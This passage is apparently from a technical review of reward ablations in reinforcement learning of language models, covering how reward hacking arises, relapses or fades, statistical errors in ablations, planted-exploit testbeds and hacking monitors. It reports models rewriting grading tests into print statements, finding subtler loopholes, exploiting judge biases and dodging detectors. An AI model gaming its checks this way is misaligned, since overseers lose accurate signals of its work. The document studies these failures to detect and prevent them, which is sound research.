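Policies have also switched to whichever exploit still earns reward in other experiments. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalizing the hacks that a detector could catch led to policies with a high rate of hacks it couldn't catch. Liu, Mou and colleagues found something similar outside programming in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). They trained a model to devise strategies under 72 simulated sets of regulations. Whenever it exploited a loophole, they added a rule against that loophole to its instructions, and the model then found subtler loopholes. The reward encouraged this by giving nothing to plans that broke an added rule and extra credit to plans that beat the best score so far. The experiment shows that a policy can keep finding exploits when the reward favours new ones, which is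 a more demanding situation than the removal of one term.

An exploit can also disappear temporarily when no reward term has been removed. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code. For about ten steps the models often tried this and failed, because they wrote tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they went back to rewriting the tests and replaced the checks with print statements. This happened with all five seeds for both models. If an experimenter had removed a reward term at step 10 and stopped at step 25, the removal would have seemed to work even if the term had nothing to do with the exploit.

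The relapse depended on how much reward the models could earn by solving the problems. With easier problems, one of the two models kept solving them and never relapsed, but the other, which solved fewer, still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models relapsed sooner. So a policy that stops hacking after a term is removed may start again when the problems get harder, if some exploit remains open.

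Improving the reward doesn't always fix a policy that has already learned to exploit it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained small language models for four rounds, with an improved reward model in each, and used a much larger reward model as a substitute for human judgment. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint every round did best. Those that continued from the previous round's policy exploited the reward model again in the second round, and their average score under the larger model didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers, which leaves training with few alternatives to reinforce. These policies may have failed to recover because they could no longer explore, rather than because of a lasting bias towards the old exploit.

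### Exploits that did disappear

The clearest case of unlearning comes from *MONA* (2025), which tested a training method of the same name designed to prevent multi-step hacks. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, although the designer wants only one box pushed in. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then collect points for every box. The method rewards each move only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of how promising it is, so the agent gets no credit for blocking the camera from the points it collects later.

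The researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the trick and learned the intended task in about as many steps as a new policy needed. The results were similar in all three trials. A later reproduction, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reports 91.5% hacking under ordinary training and none under MONA from the start. Together, these results suggest that the behaviour needs its incentive both to arise and to continue. However, the overseer's judgments came from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the new reward actively taught the right behaviour. In the unlearning test, the researchers also didn't restore the old reward to see how quickly the trick returned.

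Adding a penalty goes further than removing a term, because it punishes the behaviour instead of merely not rewarding it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model watch for undesirable habits during training and write penalties against them. This suppressed habits that otherwise spread to most responses, but it can't show that the habits would have faded if the researchers had only stopped rewarding them.

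Residue can also come from training that precedes reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model first learned from example solutions, some of which were hacks. Interventions during the later reinforcement learning kept hacking below 20%. When the researchers instead removed the hacks from the examples and ran the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero, even though the incentive to hack remained. An ablation that varied only the reward would not have shown that those examples mattered.

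A policy trained from scratch on a corrected reward can still deteriorate if training continues long enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training policies this way for traffic control, blood-glucose management and pandemic response. All three repaired rewards produced near-optimal policies, but the glucose policy deteriorated with much longer training, even though it had never trained on the faulty reward.

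## Sources of error in a reward ablation

A difference in behaviour between two arms can have causes besides the obvious one, the missing reward term. Removing a term changes how strongly the other terms drive training, and it may remove help the policy needed to learn anything. Chance also matters, since two arms with the same reward would rarely finish with the same score.

### Changed scale

GRPO divides by the spread of total reward in each group, so removing one term strengthens the rest. In the earlier example with correctness and citations, the increase was two-thirds. It can be much larger when the terms have different ranges, as with these four answers to one prompt:

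| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Total | Advantage with both terms | Advantage with r₁ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.73 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.21 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | +0.73 | −1.00 |

The total reward has a standard deviation of 2.06, so after dividing by it, a one-point difference in r₁ becomes 1/2.06 = 0.485. Without r₂, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the same difference becomes 2.0. Removing r₂ therefore makes the training signal from r₁ about four times as strong.

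Suppose r₁ measures correctness and r₂ measures citations, and the policy trained without r₂ gives better answers after 500 steps. This doesn't show that the original policy was exploiting r₂, because removing r₂ also made the push towards correctness four times as strong. The ablated policy might have improved faster even if r₂ could not be gamed. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, extends *LongWriter-Zero*'s warning about large-scale reward terms to GRPO. r₂ does slow learning on the other terms, but the remedy is to reduce its range rather than improve the citation check.

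The experimenter can separate the two effects by rescaling the reward in the ablated arm. If the training program still records r₂, that reward can be divided by the spread the total would have had with r₂ included. However, most teams train with Adam or a similar optimizer, which adjusts its steps to the typical size of recent gradients and so largely cancels a uniform reduction in their size. An extra ablated arm with a lower learning rate is a more reliable check.

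GDPO, a variant of GRPO, avoids most of the problem. It standardizes each term separately within the group, adds the results, and then standardizes the sums across the whole training batch (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *GDPO*). If every group looked like the one above, a one-point difference in r₁ would be worth 1.41 with r₂ and 2.0 without it, an increase of 41% instead of 312%. With five uncorrelated terms of equal weight, removing one would strengthen the others by about 12%.

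Switching to GDPO changes the training under investigation, though. In the example, r₂ dominated because of its larger range, and that dominance, which GDPO removes, may be why the policy exploited it. A team investigating a failure under GRPO therefore has to retrain the full-reward arm with GDPO and check that the failure still happens.

Dropping the division would also make a point in r₁ worth the same in every arm. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task with a format term from 0 to 1 and a correctness term from −3 to 3. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model five times with each method. Under ordinary GRPO, 76% of its test outputs had the right format, compared with 81% under GDPO and none without the division. A likely reason is that the division magnifies small differences in groups where only the format varies, and without it the correctness term, which has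 six times the range, outweighs the format term.

### Noise as a stand-in

Another remedy is to keep r₂ in the reward but shuffle its scores among the answers in each group. The total keeps about the same spread, but no behaviour reliably earns more from r₂. In the example, a point in r₁ is then worth between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the shuffle, and 0.50 on average, which is close to the original 0.485. The difference between the full-reward arm and the shuffled arm shows what the policy learned from r₂. The remaining difference, between the shuffled arm and the ablated arm, shows the effect of the change in scale, plus any effect of the noise itself.

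Noise can raise benchmark scores considerably, as the random-reward results in the Interconnects article showed. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and co-authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly assigned rewards. *Checking the Checkers* puts the gain on the MATH-500 benchmark at 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and some models from other families got worse.

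Researchers still disagree about why training with random rewards can improve a model's scores. Shao and co-authors suspect clipping, a cap on how far one update can move the policy, which may reinforce behaviours the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math, the useful behaviour would be solving problems in the style of computer code. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. Other researchers attribute the improvement to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems, and others argue that misplaced rewards harm stronger models less.

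None of these explanations covers everything Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test questions can't fully explain the results. They collected answers from two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later. They then assigned random rewards to the answers and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and answer set.

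| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same noise, so the effect depends on the model as well as on which answers happen to earn reward. It also depends on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a slightly later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they also removed the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

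In all these experiments, noise was the entire reward. It may matter less alongside a working correctness term, but experimenters shouldn't assume that a shuffled arm is a neutral control. Comparing that arm with the starting model, and repeating it with many seeds, will show whether the noise has an effect of its own.

### Lost guidance

Some reward terms exist to help the policy learn, and removing one of them can stop learning even though the best possible policy stays the same. The clearest case is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ that rates how promising each situation is. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

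F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving somewhere more promising and penalises it for moving back. A plain bonus for each step towards a door has no such penalty, so a robot could earn reward indefinitely by stepping back and forth. The discount factor γ is a number up to 1, and lower values make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the shaping penalty for the return step exactly cancels the reward for the outward step.

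The extra rewards cancel over a whole episode too. If the agent passes through situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every Φ in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which no action can change. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's value and leaves their ranking alone.

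A potential-based shaping term can determine whether an agent learns at all, even though it doesn't change which policy is optimal. Suppose an agent has to make ten two-way choices correctly to earn a single point. An agent that guesses succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts, so it learns almost nothing from its early attempts. If the potential Φ counts the correct choices so far, the agent also gets a reward for each correct choice. DQN and similar methods update their estimates after each step, so their estimates for correct choices rise long before the agent first reaches the goal. An experimenter who removed the shaping term and stopped training after a few hundred attempts would see performance drop to nearly zero.

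Language models trained with GRPO usually get one score for a complete answer. Under this scoring, a true potential-based term adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group average, so the term gives no guidance. A term that does provide useful guidance must add more to some answers than to others, so it can change which answer earns the most reward, and the policy may exploit it.

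A partial-credit term might be essential in the first 200 steps, when the model almost never gets a full answer right, but exploited by step 1,000. If an ablation removed the term from the start, the model would learn little. The experimenter would see quality fall and call the term useful, although it is useful only in the early steps.

The experimenter can detect this error by comparing the ablated arm with the starting model, to see whether the arm learned anything, and by counting the groups that gave no training signal because every answer earned the same reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that such groups are common even when the correctness check makes no mistakes. If the ablated arm has stalled, the experimenter can give it easier problems, or remove the reward term only after the policy is competent, as in the three-arm design of the previous section.

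A model's accuracy before training is a poor guide to whether it will stall. Mao and colleagues describe two OLMo checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of their arithmetic problems at the start. Under the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. One model may therefore need a guidance term that another with the same starting accuracy can do without.

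### Chance

Suppose the final scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each arm has three seeds. The difference between two arms' averages then has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3), or about 3.3 points. A 6-point difference is only 1.8 standard errors, and with so few runs its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +15, so removing the term may have had no effect. The team would need about eight seeds per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point effect at the 5% significance level. Testing the same six models on more questions wouldn't help much, because most of the variation comes from training.

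In a leave-one-out experiment, every comparison uses the same full-reward arm. If its runs go badly by chance, every removal looks like an improvement, and the experimenter may mistake these results for independent evidence. Giving that arm extra seeds makes such bad luck less likely and can slightly improve precision. With five removals and 30 runs in total, ten runs for the full reward and four for each ablated arm give a standard error of 2.4 points per comparison, against 2.5 with five runs per arm.

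Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Five removals scored on three held-out measures give 15 comparisons. If none of the terms had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 54%. The comparisons aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but the team should still decide in advance which comparison will settle the question and repeat any surprising result with new seeds.

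These calculations assume that scores cluster around an average. Reward hacking often violates that assumption, because a run either finds the exploit or doesn't. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which a language-model judge passed or failed each answer. Five of ten seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted, so an average over the ten runs would not represent any of them.

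Suppose half of all runs hack whether or not the reward includes the suspect term. With three seeds per arm, there is a one-in-eight chance that no full-reward run hacks and the team sees no problem to explain. There is also an 11% chance that the ablated arm has at least two fewer hacked runs than the full-reward arm, which the team could easily mistake for a successful removal. With ten seeds per arm, a drop from five hacked runs to none is reasonably convincing, because chance alone would split five hacked runs that unevenly between the arms only about 3% of the time.

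A few extreme runs can also dominate an average. In the same experiment, the researchers made the judge more resistant to the answers that had fooled it. The average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, but the median fell only from 168 to 40, so much of the drop in the average came from a few very bad runs.

The random-reward results are even more lopsided. When Mao and colleagues trained the later checkpoint on answers from the earlier one, the average gain over 16 runs was 4.5 points. One run climbed from 13.5% to 80%, a gain of 66.5 points, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. An experimenter with three seeds would have had about a one-in-five chance of including the exceptional run and reporting an average gain of more than 20 points, and otherwise would probably have found almost no gain. Plotting every run and counting how many hacked avoids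 this error better than any significance test on the averages.

### Runs too short and models too small

An ablation can't find an exploit that the full-reward policy hasn't discovered yet. In the experiments by Pan and co-authors mentioned earlier, hacking appeared abruptly as agents became more capable, so a smooth training curve is weak evidence that hacking won't appear in the next few hundred steps.

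Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long discovery can take. They built a training environment called CHERRL, in which a language-model judge scores each answer against a rubric and a second judge adds a bonus for some irrelevant feature:

R = rubric score + α × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, phrases that bless the reader, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one on instruction following and one on health. The table gives the step at which hacking began.

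| Planted feature | Instruction-following data | Health data |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessings | Never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed structure | 301 | Never |

A team that stopped at step 100 would have seen hacking in two of the eight settings, and one that stopped at step 400 would have seen it in four. The exact onset step depends on how onset is defined. Wang and colleagues defined it as the point where both the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed a threshold, and they tried twelve combinations of thresholds. For the fixed structure, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 across these combinations.

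The model was quicker to exploit features that, in the first 60 steps, were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, or slightly more common. Self-praise was much rarer in successful answers, with an odds ratio of 0.53 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other, and the model was slow to exploit it. The researchers' explanation is that training reinforces whatever accompanies a good answer. If a suspicious behaviour appears mostly in bad answers in the early logs, the team should plan for a long run. This rests on only six settings and one small model, but the order held within both datasets.

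A related experiment in *Checking the Checkers* planted false rewards in arithmetic tasks, each tied to a trigger in the model's answer. The damage depended on how often the model produced the trigger before training, multiplied by how much reward the trigger gained. Rewarding wrong answers that contained the word "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that was falsely rewarded only half the time.

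A policy needs the ability to exploit a flaw in the reward as well as the opportunity. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the words, blessings and self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the fixed structure. The fixed structure also spread slowly during training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. Raising a term's weight therefore won't always reveal its faults sooner.

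A small model may be unable to produce an exploit that a larger one finds easily, so finding no exploit in a small-model trial doesn't show that the reward term is safe in the full run. Susceptibility also depends on model family. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted hacking even after training on examples that included hacks, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

The simplest safeguard is to train the full-reward arm until reward hacking appears, then run every arm well past that step. If an ablated arm still hasn't hacked, the experimenter can report only that hacking had not begun by the end of its run, because removing the term may have delayed hacking rather than prevented it. Asking the model to perform the suspected exploit, as Wang and colleagues did, is an easy way to test whether it can. The arms that the final conclusion rests on should use the model the team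 intends to deploy.

### Redesigning until the score improves

Teams usually run more than one ablation. In each round, they find a suspect term, rewrite it, retrain the policy and check the held-out score. After enough rounds, the held-out score has influenced the reward almost as much as if it had been one of the terms.

Suppose a team tries twenty equally good versions of a reward and trains each one three times. If the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, the best of the twenty averages will exceed the true value by 4.3 points on average, purely by luck. The team would adopt that version and credit the gain to its latest change. The team can guard against this by retraining the winner with new seeds and scoring it on a second held-out measure that nobody looked at during the redesign.

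A benchmark can also be compromised before the ablation begins if the model has already seen the answers. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructs the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If reinforcement learning merely helps a model recall such answers, almost any reward can appear to raise quality. Problems published after the model's training-data cutoff are a safer held-out measure.

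Booth and co-authors (2023) warned that a reward refined by trial and error can also overfit to the learning algorithm used to refine it. The GDPO experiments contain a likely example. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with one reward term for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. They then changed the reward so that the length term counted only when the answer was correct, and tested the original and modified rewards under both training methods.

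| Training method | Average accuracy, no gate | Average accuracy, gate | AMC accuracy, no gate | AMC accuracy, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.3% | 68.3% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| GDPO | 68.9% | 70.3% | 84.0% | 85.9% |

The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AMC. A team using GRPO would conclude that the gate had no effect on accuracy, or slightly lowered it on AMC, while a team using GDPO would adopt the gate. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them, but the experiment shows why an ablation result should be attributed to the reward and the training method together.

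Repeating the two most important arms with a different algorithm, and preferably a different model family, would show how well the result generalizes. Few researchers repeat them with a different model family. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

### Testing ablations on planted exploits

Normally nobody can check whether an ablation identified the right term, because nobody knows for certain which term the policy was exploiting. In CHERRL this is known, because the researchers planted the faulty term themselves and recorded the clean rubric score separately. Researchers could therefore use the same environment to measure how often an ablation misses an exploited term and how often it wrongly flags a harmless one.

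Wang and colleagues did something close to the first half of this. For the six settings in which hacking occurred, they compared a model trained with the planted bonus to one trained without it, which amounts to removing one reward term. The table shows the change in score from leaving out the bonus. The benchmark closest to the training task is IFBench for the instruction-following data and HealthBench for the health data.

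| Bonus left out | Nearest benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Words (instructions) | +6.0 | −1.0 |
| Self-praise (instructions) | +9.6 | −2.0 |
| Structure (instructions) | +6.0 | +1.5 |
| Words (health) | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Self-praise (health) | +11.3 | +2.1 |
| Blessings (health) | +4.2 | −0.1 |

Removing the bonus raised quality on the nearest benchmark in all six cases, so an ablation would have identified every exploited term. On Arena-Hard, the general chatbot benchmark, removing it lowered the score in three of the six cases, though in one by only 0.1. An experimenter who relied on Arena-Hard would have concluded that rewarding self-praise helped a model trained to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model that judges Arena-Hard also favors some of the traits that the bonuses rewarded.

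The comparison can't give a false-alarm rate, because the policy had exploited every term in it. The two settings in which hacking never began could test for false alarms, since an ablation should not flag their terms. A fuller test would mix one faulty term with several sound ones and have an experimenter run the ablation without knowing which is faulty. Planting two faulty terms would show how often masking causes leave-one-out ablation to miss them. CHERRL allows several planted features at once, but each published run used only one.

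Interpreting a result requires both error rates. Suppose such tests showed that ablation flags 90% of exploited terms and wrongly flags 15% of sound ones. For a reward with one exploited term and four sound ones, an ablation would on average produce 0.9 correct flags and 0.6 false ones, so only about 60% of flagged terms would actually be exploited.

Wang and colleagues instead tested a method that doesn't require retraining the policy. Their detector, a language-model agent, reads the training logs without seeing the planted bonus and estimates when hacking began. The better of its two versions flagged all six hacked runs, and its estimates of the start were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which checked a fixed sample of answers, each missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't include a false-alarm rate either.

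*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants exploits in text games such as Wordle and Battleship. Its testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, adds a mock file system whose files may contain the solution, source code with a bug, or the opponent's instructions. In some games, the agent can also write messages into the opponent's prompt. The program automatically records when an agent uses one of these exploits, so no judge has to decide whether the agent hacked.

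Across 12 finished models, the average rate of hacking ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. A model's behaviour with one exploit was a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the solution file but exploited the bugs in 28% of trials. Roth and colleagues also found that most models hacked more often as the games got harder, which is another reason to run an ablation on problems as hard as the real ones.

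Hack-Verifiable TextArena would have to be adapted to test reward ablations. Its exploits are in the game rather than in a reward term, so an experimenter would have to close them one at a time, as Beigi and colleagues did with their programming loopholes, or add a reward term for using one. Roth and colleagues tested only finished models and leave training to future work. They acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, so even an automatic record can overstate deliberate exploitation.

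Neither paper reports how often a reward ablation misses an exploited term or wrongly flags a sound one. A first estimate could feasibly come from comparing all eight CHERRL settings with a clean arm for each dataset. With five seeds per arm, this would take 50 training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The measured error rates would probably be lower than in practice, because a planted bonus for one plainly defined feature is easier to isolate than a fault the designer never noticed.

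## What must be recorded, and what the designer must still decide

Even a reward ablation without any of these errors would leave the designer with a choice. Gilbert and colleagues point out, in the Berkeley white paper that proposed such experiments, that several workable reward definitions may remain after an ablation, and that these can reflect different ideas of the designer's job.

### Designing a dishwasher or teaching a child

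In the white paper's example of a system that learns to wash dishes, the designer should ask whether the work is more like designing a dishwasher or teaching a child to wash up. A dishwasher works towards a proxy for a clean dish, without any understanding of what dishes are for. A designer who takes that approach supplies a measure of cleanliness and lets the system find its own method, and the household may end up rearranging the sink, towels and counter around it. A designer who teaches instead gives frequent feedback on a task people already know how to do. According to the white paper, this leaves the activity itself unchanged.

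Suppose a designer builds one reward of each kind, and both pass an ablation because neither has an exploited term. The two robots wash equally well and break equally few plates. Whether more measurement can settle the choice between the rewards depends on why the designer has not yet chosen.

The first robot might occupy the sink for three hours every evening and the second for one. If everyone in the house wants the sink free, timing the robots settles which is better, and the held-out measures were incomplete because they left out sink time. But one person may want the sink free while another, who is often ill, wants the dishes as close to sterile as possible. They can agree on every measurement and still want different robots, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count for more. The designer can quickly tell the two situations apart by asking whether the result of a proposed measurement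 would change the minds of the people who disagree.

Some effects also appear only after deployment. Gilbert and colleagues call the changes a system causes in the world around it exo-feedback. For instance, video recommendations may encourage creators to make outrage and conspiracy content because it attracts attention. An ablation on last year's videos can't detect this, since creators made those videos before the new policy existed. The designer has to choose a reward without evidence of these effects and keep measuring after deployment.

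In the four-policy example, the team faces this kind of choice between the balanced policy and the plain one. The expert readers prefer the balanced policy, which cites more, although the plain policy is correct more often. A survey could show whether the intended readers check sources. If only half do, the team must decide which half to serve, or offer two versions.

Human approval is also a proxy, which makes the contrast between dishwashers and children less sharp. A child praised for an empty sink may learn to hide dirty pans in the oven, and the reward models that favoured long answers are another example. A designer who chooses to teach therefore still has to check what the feedback rewards.

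Gilbert and colleagues also worry that a company whose system manages traffic or energy could decide alone what a whole city optimizes for. They want designers to document their choices so that regulators, courts and the public can examine them.

### What a reader would get wrong

For ablations, the white paper calls for a documented experimental procedure, which may include the planning horizon and the metrics the designer included or rejected, with reasons. It also calls for detailed measurements of behaviour that the reward doesn't cover.

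Unless the designer records the procedure, a reader can't tell what the experiment tested. "We removed the citation reward and quality held steady" could describe a model that never trained with that reward or, as in *DR Tulu*, one that stopped training with it halfway. A reader who assumed the model never trained with the reward would conclude that it was never needed.

A reward term can matter at one planning horizon, which is how far ahead the policy takes consequences into account, and not at another. Gilbert and colleagues describe a self-driving car that slams on the brakes just before a stop sign if its horizon is too short. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or prepare for busy junctions miles ahead.

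In many systems the discount factor γ sets the horizon. Suppose that easing off the accelerator lowers a car's reward by 1 point now but earns 2 points from a fuel term 1,000 steps later. With γ = 0.999, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.74, so the car doesn't ease off, and removing the fuel term changes nothing. With γ = 0.9999, it is worth about 1.81, and removing the term changes how the car drives. A reader who saw only the first result, without γ, would conclude that the fuel term has no effect.

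The record should include rejected metrics, because readers can't tell from the final reward whether its designers never thought of a brevity term or tried one and found that the policy exploited it. Without that record, another team might add the term and repeat the failure. The record should also explain why each metric was rejected, since a term that failed because of a faulty checker may be worth trying again with a better one. In the white paper, Gilbert and colleagues give a related example from sensor design. They say Tesla made its Autopilot driving software rely on cameras alone without documenting how the change affected behaviour such as following distance. They argue that outsiders therefore can't evaluate whether the change helped or harmed Tesla owners and other road users.

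Measurements outside the reward reveal damage that no reward term covers. The car that brakes late may never hit anything, but it makes the drivers behind it react defensively. If the experimenter logs only the car's own collisions, progress and fuel use, every arm of the experiment can look equally safe.

### The Reward Reports template

The white paper outlines a document for recording this information. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023) develops the outline into a template with 26 entries in six sections.

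| Section | What the designer enters |
|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates, contact and further sources |
| Optimization intent | Goal, metrics in the reward, oversight metrics outside it, known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who runs the system, whom it affects, how they can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | Reward formula and scaling, measurement, algorithm, data, limitations |
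| Evaluation | Test environment, results, how far they apply to real use, required standards |
| System maintenance | Review schedule, events that trigger a review, change log |

The change log is the main difference from earlier documentation, such as model cards for trained models and datasheets for datasets, which describes something finished. Each time the designers revise the system, they record in the log what they changed, why, and what they had learned since the previous version.

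The template has no separate entry for ablations. They fit best in the entry for offline evaluations, where designers are supposed to compare the behaviour that alternative specifications produce. That entry's examples of things to vary are states, observations and actions, so a designer who followed them literally might never vary the reward. The template only partly covers rejected metrics, through a question about why each oversight metric is not part of the reward.

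One of the filled-in examples is a traffic controller built with Project Flow, a real platform for training such systems in simulation. The deployment itself is hypothetical. The controller recommends accelerations to self-driving cars near a motorway exit in Oakland, California, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. At each moment it earns

r = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 × Σ max(1 − hᵢ, 0).

Here v is the speed of the traffic, v* is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between controlled car i and the vehicle ahead. The first term rewards every moment without a crash, because a crash ends the simulation. The second penalizes traffic that is slower or faster than desired, and the third penalizes following too closely.

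| Version | Date | Change log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | October 2020 | First report, based on simulation only |
| 0.2 | January 2021 | Deployment begins, with a review every six weeks |
| 0.3 | February 2021 | Performance falls short of the simulation, so engineers lengthen the simulated road from 500 to 800 metres |
| 0.4 | April 2021 | Officials report that the controller throttles diesel vehicles, and start tracking diesel traffic |
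| 0.5 | May 2021 | Diesel traffic at the exit has fallen significantly |
| 0.6 | June 2021 | Residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets, and an emergency meeting sets up a taskforce |

According to the log, officials knew about the problem in April. They left the reward unchanged because accidents and driver complaints had not increased, but neither measure would reflect lorries using residential streets. A report that described only the June version would have left out that decision.

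The log doesn't show why the controller disfavours diesel vehicles. The speed term is an obvious candidate, since heavy vehicles accelerate slowly and lower the average speed. It also outweighs the gap term, because a drop of 1 metre per second reduces the reward as much as twenty cars each following half a second too closely. But the simulation could also be at fault, as its traffic may not have represented heavy vehicles well.

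Removing the speed term wouldn't help the designer decide, because the controller could then earn the maximum reward by stopping all traffic. A better experiment would train the controller under four conditions, with the speed term at its present weight and at a lower one, each with and without realistic lorries in the simulation.

Another example is MovieLens, a film-recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. Its report gives the exact formula, which ranks films by 0.9 times a normalized predicted rating plus 0.1 times a normalized measure of recent popularity. The researchers added popularity in version 4.0, citing evidence that it improved user satisfaction. The change log for that version lists a new interface, a choice of recommendation methods and an easier sign-up, but the popularity term appears only elsewhere in the report, so someone who read just the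 log would not learn that the reward had changed. A separate log entry for every change to the reward, with the old and new weights, would prevent this. Even with such an entry, comparing versions 3.5 and 4.0 can't isolate the effect of popularity, because so much else changed at once.

### What counts as a hack

The template covers known cases of reward hacking but not how the designers counted them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, lists five things that a defensible report of reward hacking should state. The list was written for evaluations of trained models, but all five items apply to ablations.

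- **The unit of analysis.** A 40% hacking rate could mean that every run hacks in 40% of its answers, or that 40% of the runs hack in nearly all of them. The second pattern calls for many more seeds.
- **Access to the tests or scoring code.** If the policy in one arm could read the tests and the policy in another could not, the difference between them may have nothing to do with the missing reward term.
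- **The number of independent runs.** Ten thousand answers from one trained model are still one training run.
- **The rule for judging exploits.** A long answer full of citations may be thorough or padded. A team that sets its threshold after seeing the results can make either arm look worse.
- **Persistence once the loophole is closed.** A policy that stops hacking in a repaired environment may have responded to the repair, while one that continues may have a habit, or another loophole.

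Ulurmak and Kurban also warn against reporting ratios without the underlying rates. In one benchmark of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a related model with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The second rate is about 23 times the first, but the ratio would be the same for rates of 0.01% and 0.23%. In an ablation, a fall from six hacked answers in a thousand to three would halve the rate but could easily be chance.

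Neighbouring work also reports uncertainty poorly. The survey cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The law requires some developers to document what they optimize for. Annex IV of the EU AI Act sets out the minimum technical documentation, "as applicable", for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the European Commission's online text, point 2(b) covers the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions, "what the system is designed to optimise for", and "the relevance of the different parameters". Annex XI uses nearly the same words for general-purpose models, which include large language models, and also applies them to the training process.

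Reinforcement learning optimizes for the reward, so a natural reading of both passages includes the reward terms and their weights. A developer could argue, though, that "optimized for accurate, well-sourced answers" is a sufficient description. Whether the passages cover ablations is less clear, because "parameters" could mean the reward weights, the training settings or the billions of numbers inside the network. If it means the reward weights, an ablation would be the most direct evidence of each parameter's relevance, but neither passage calls for an experiment.

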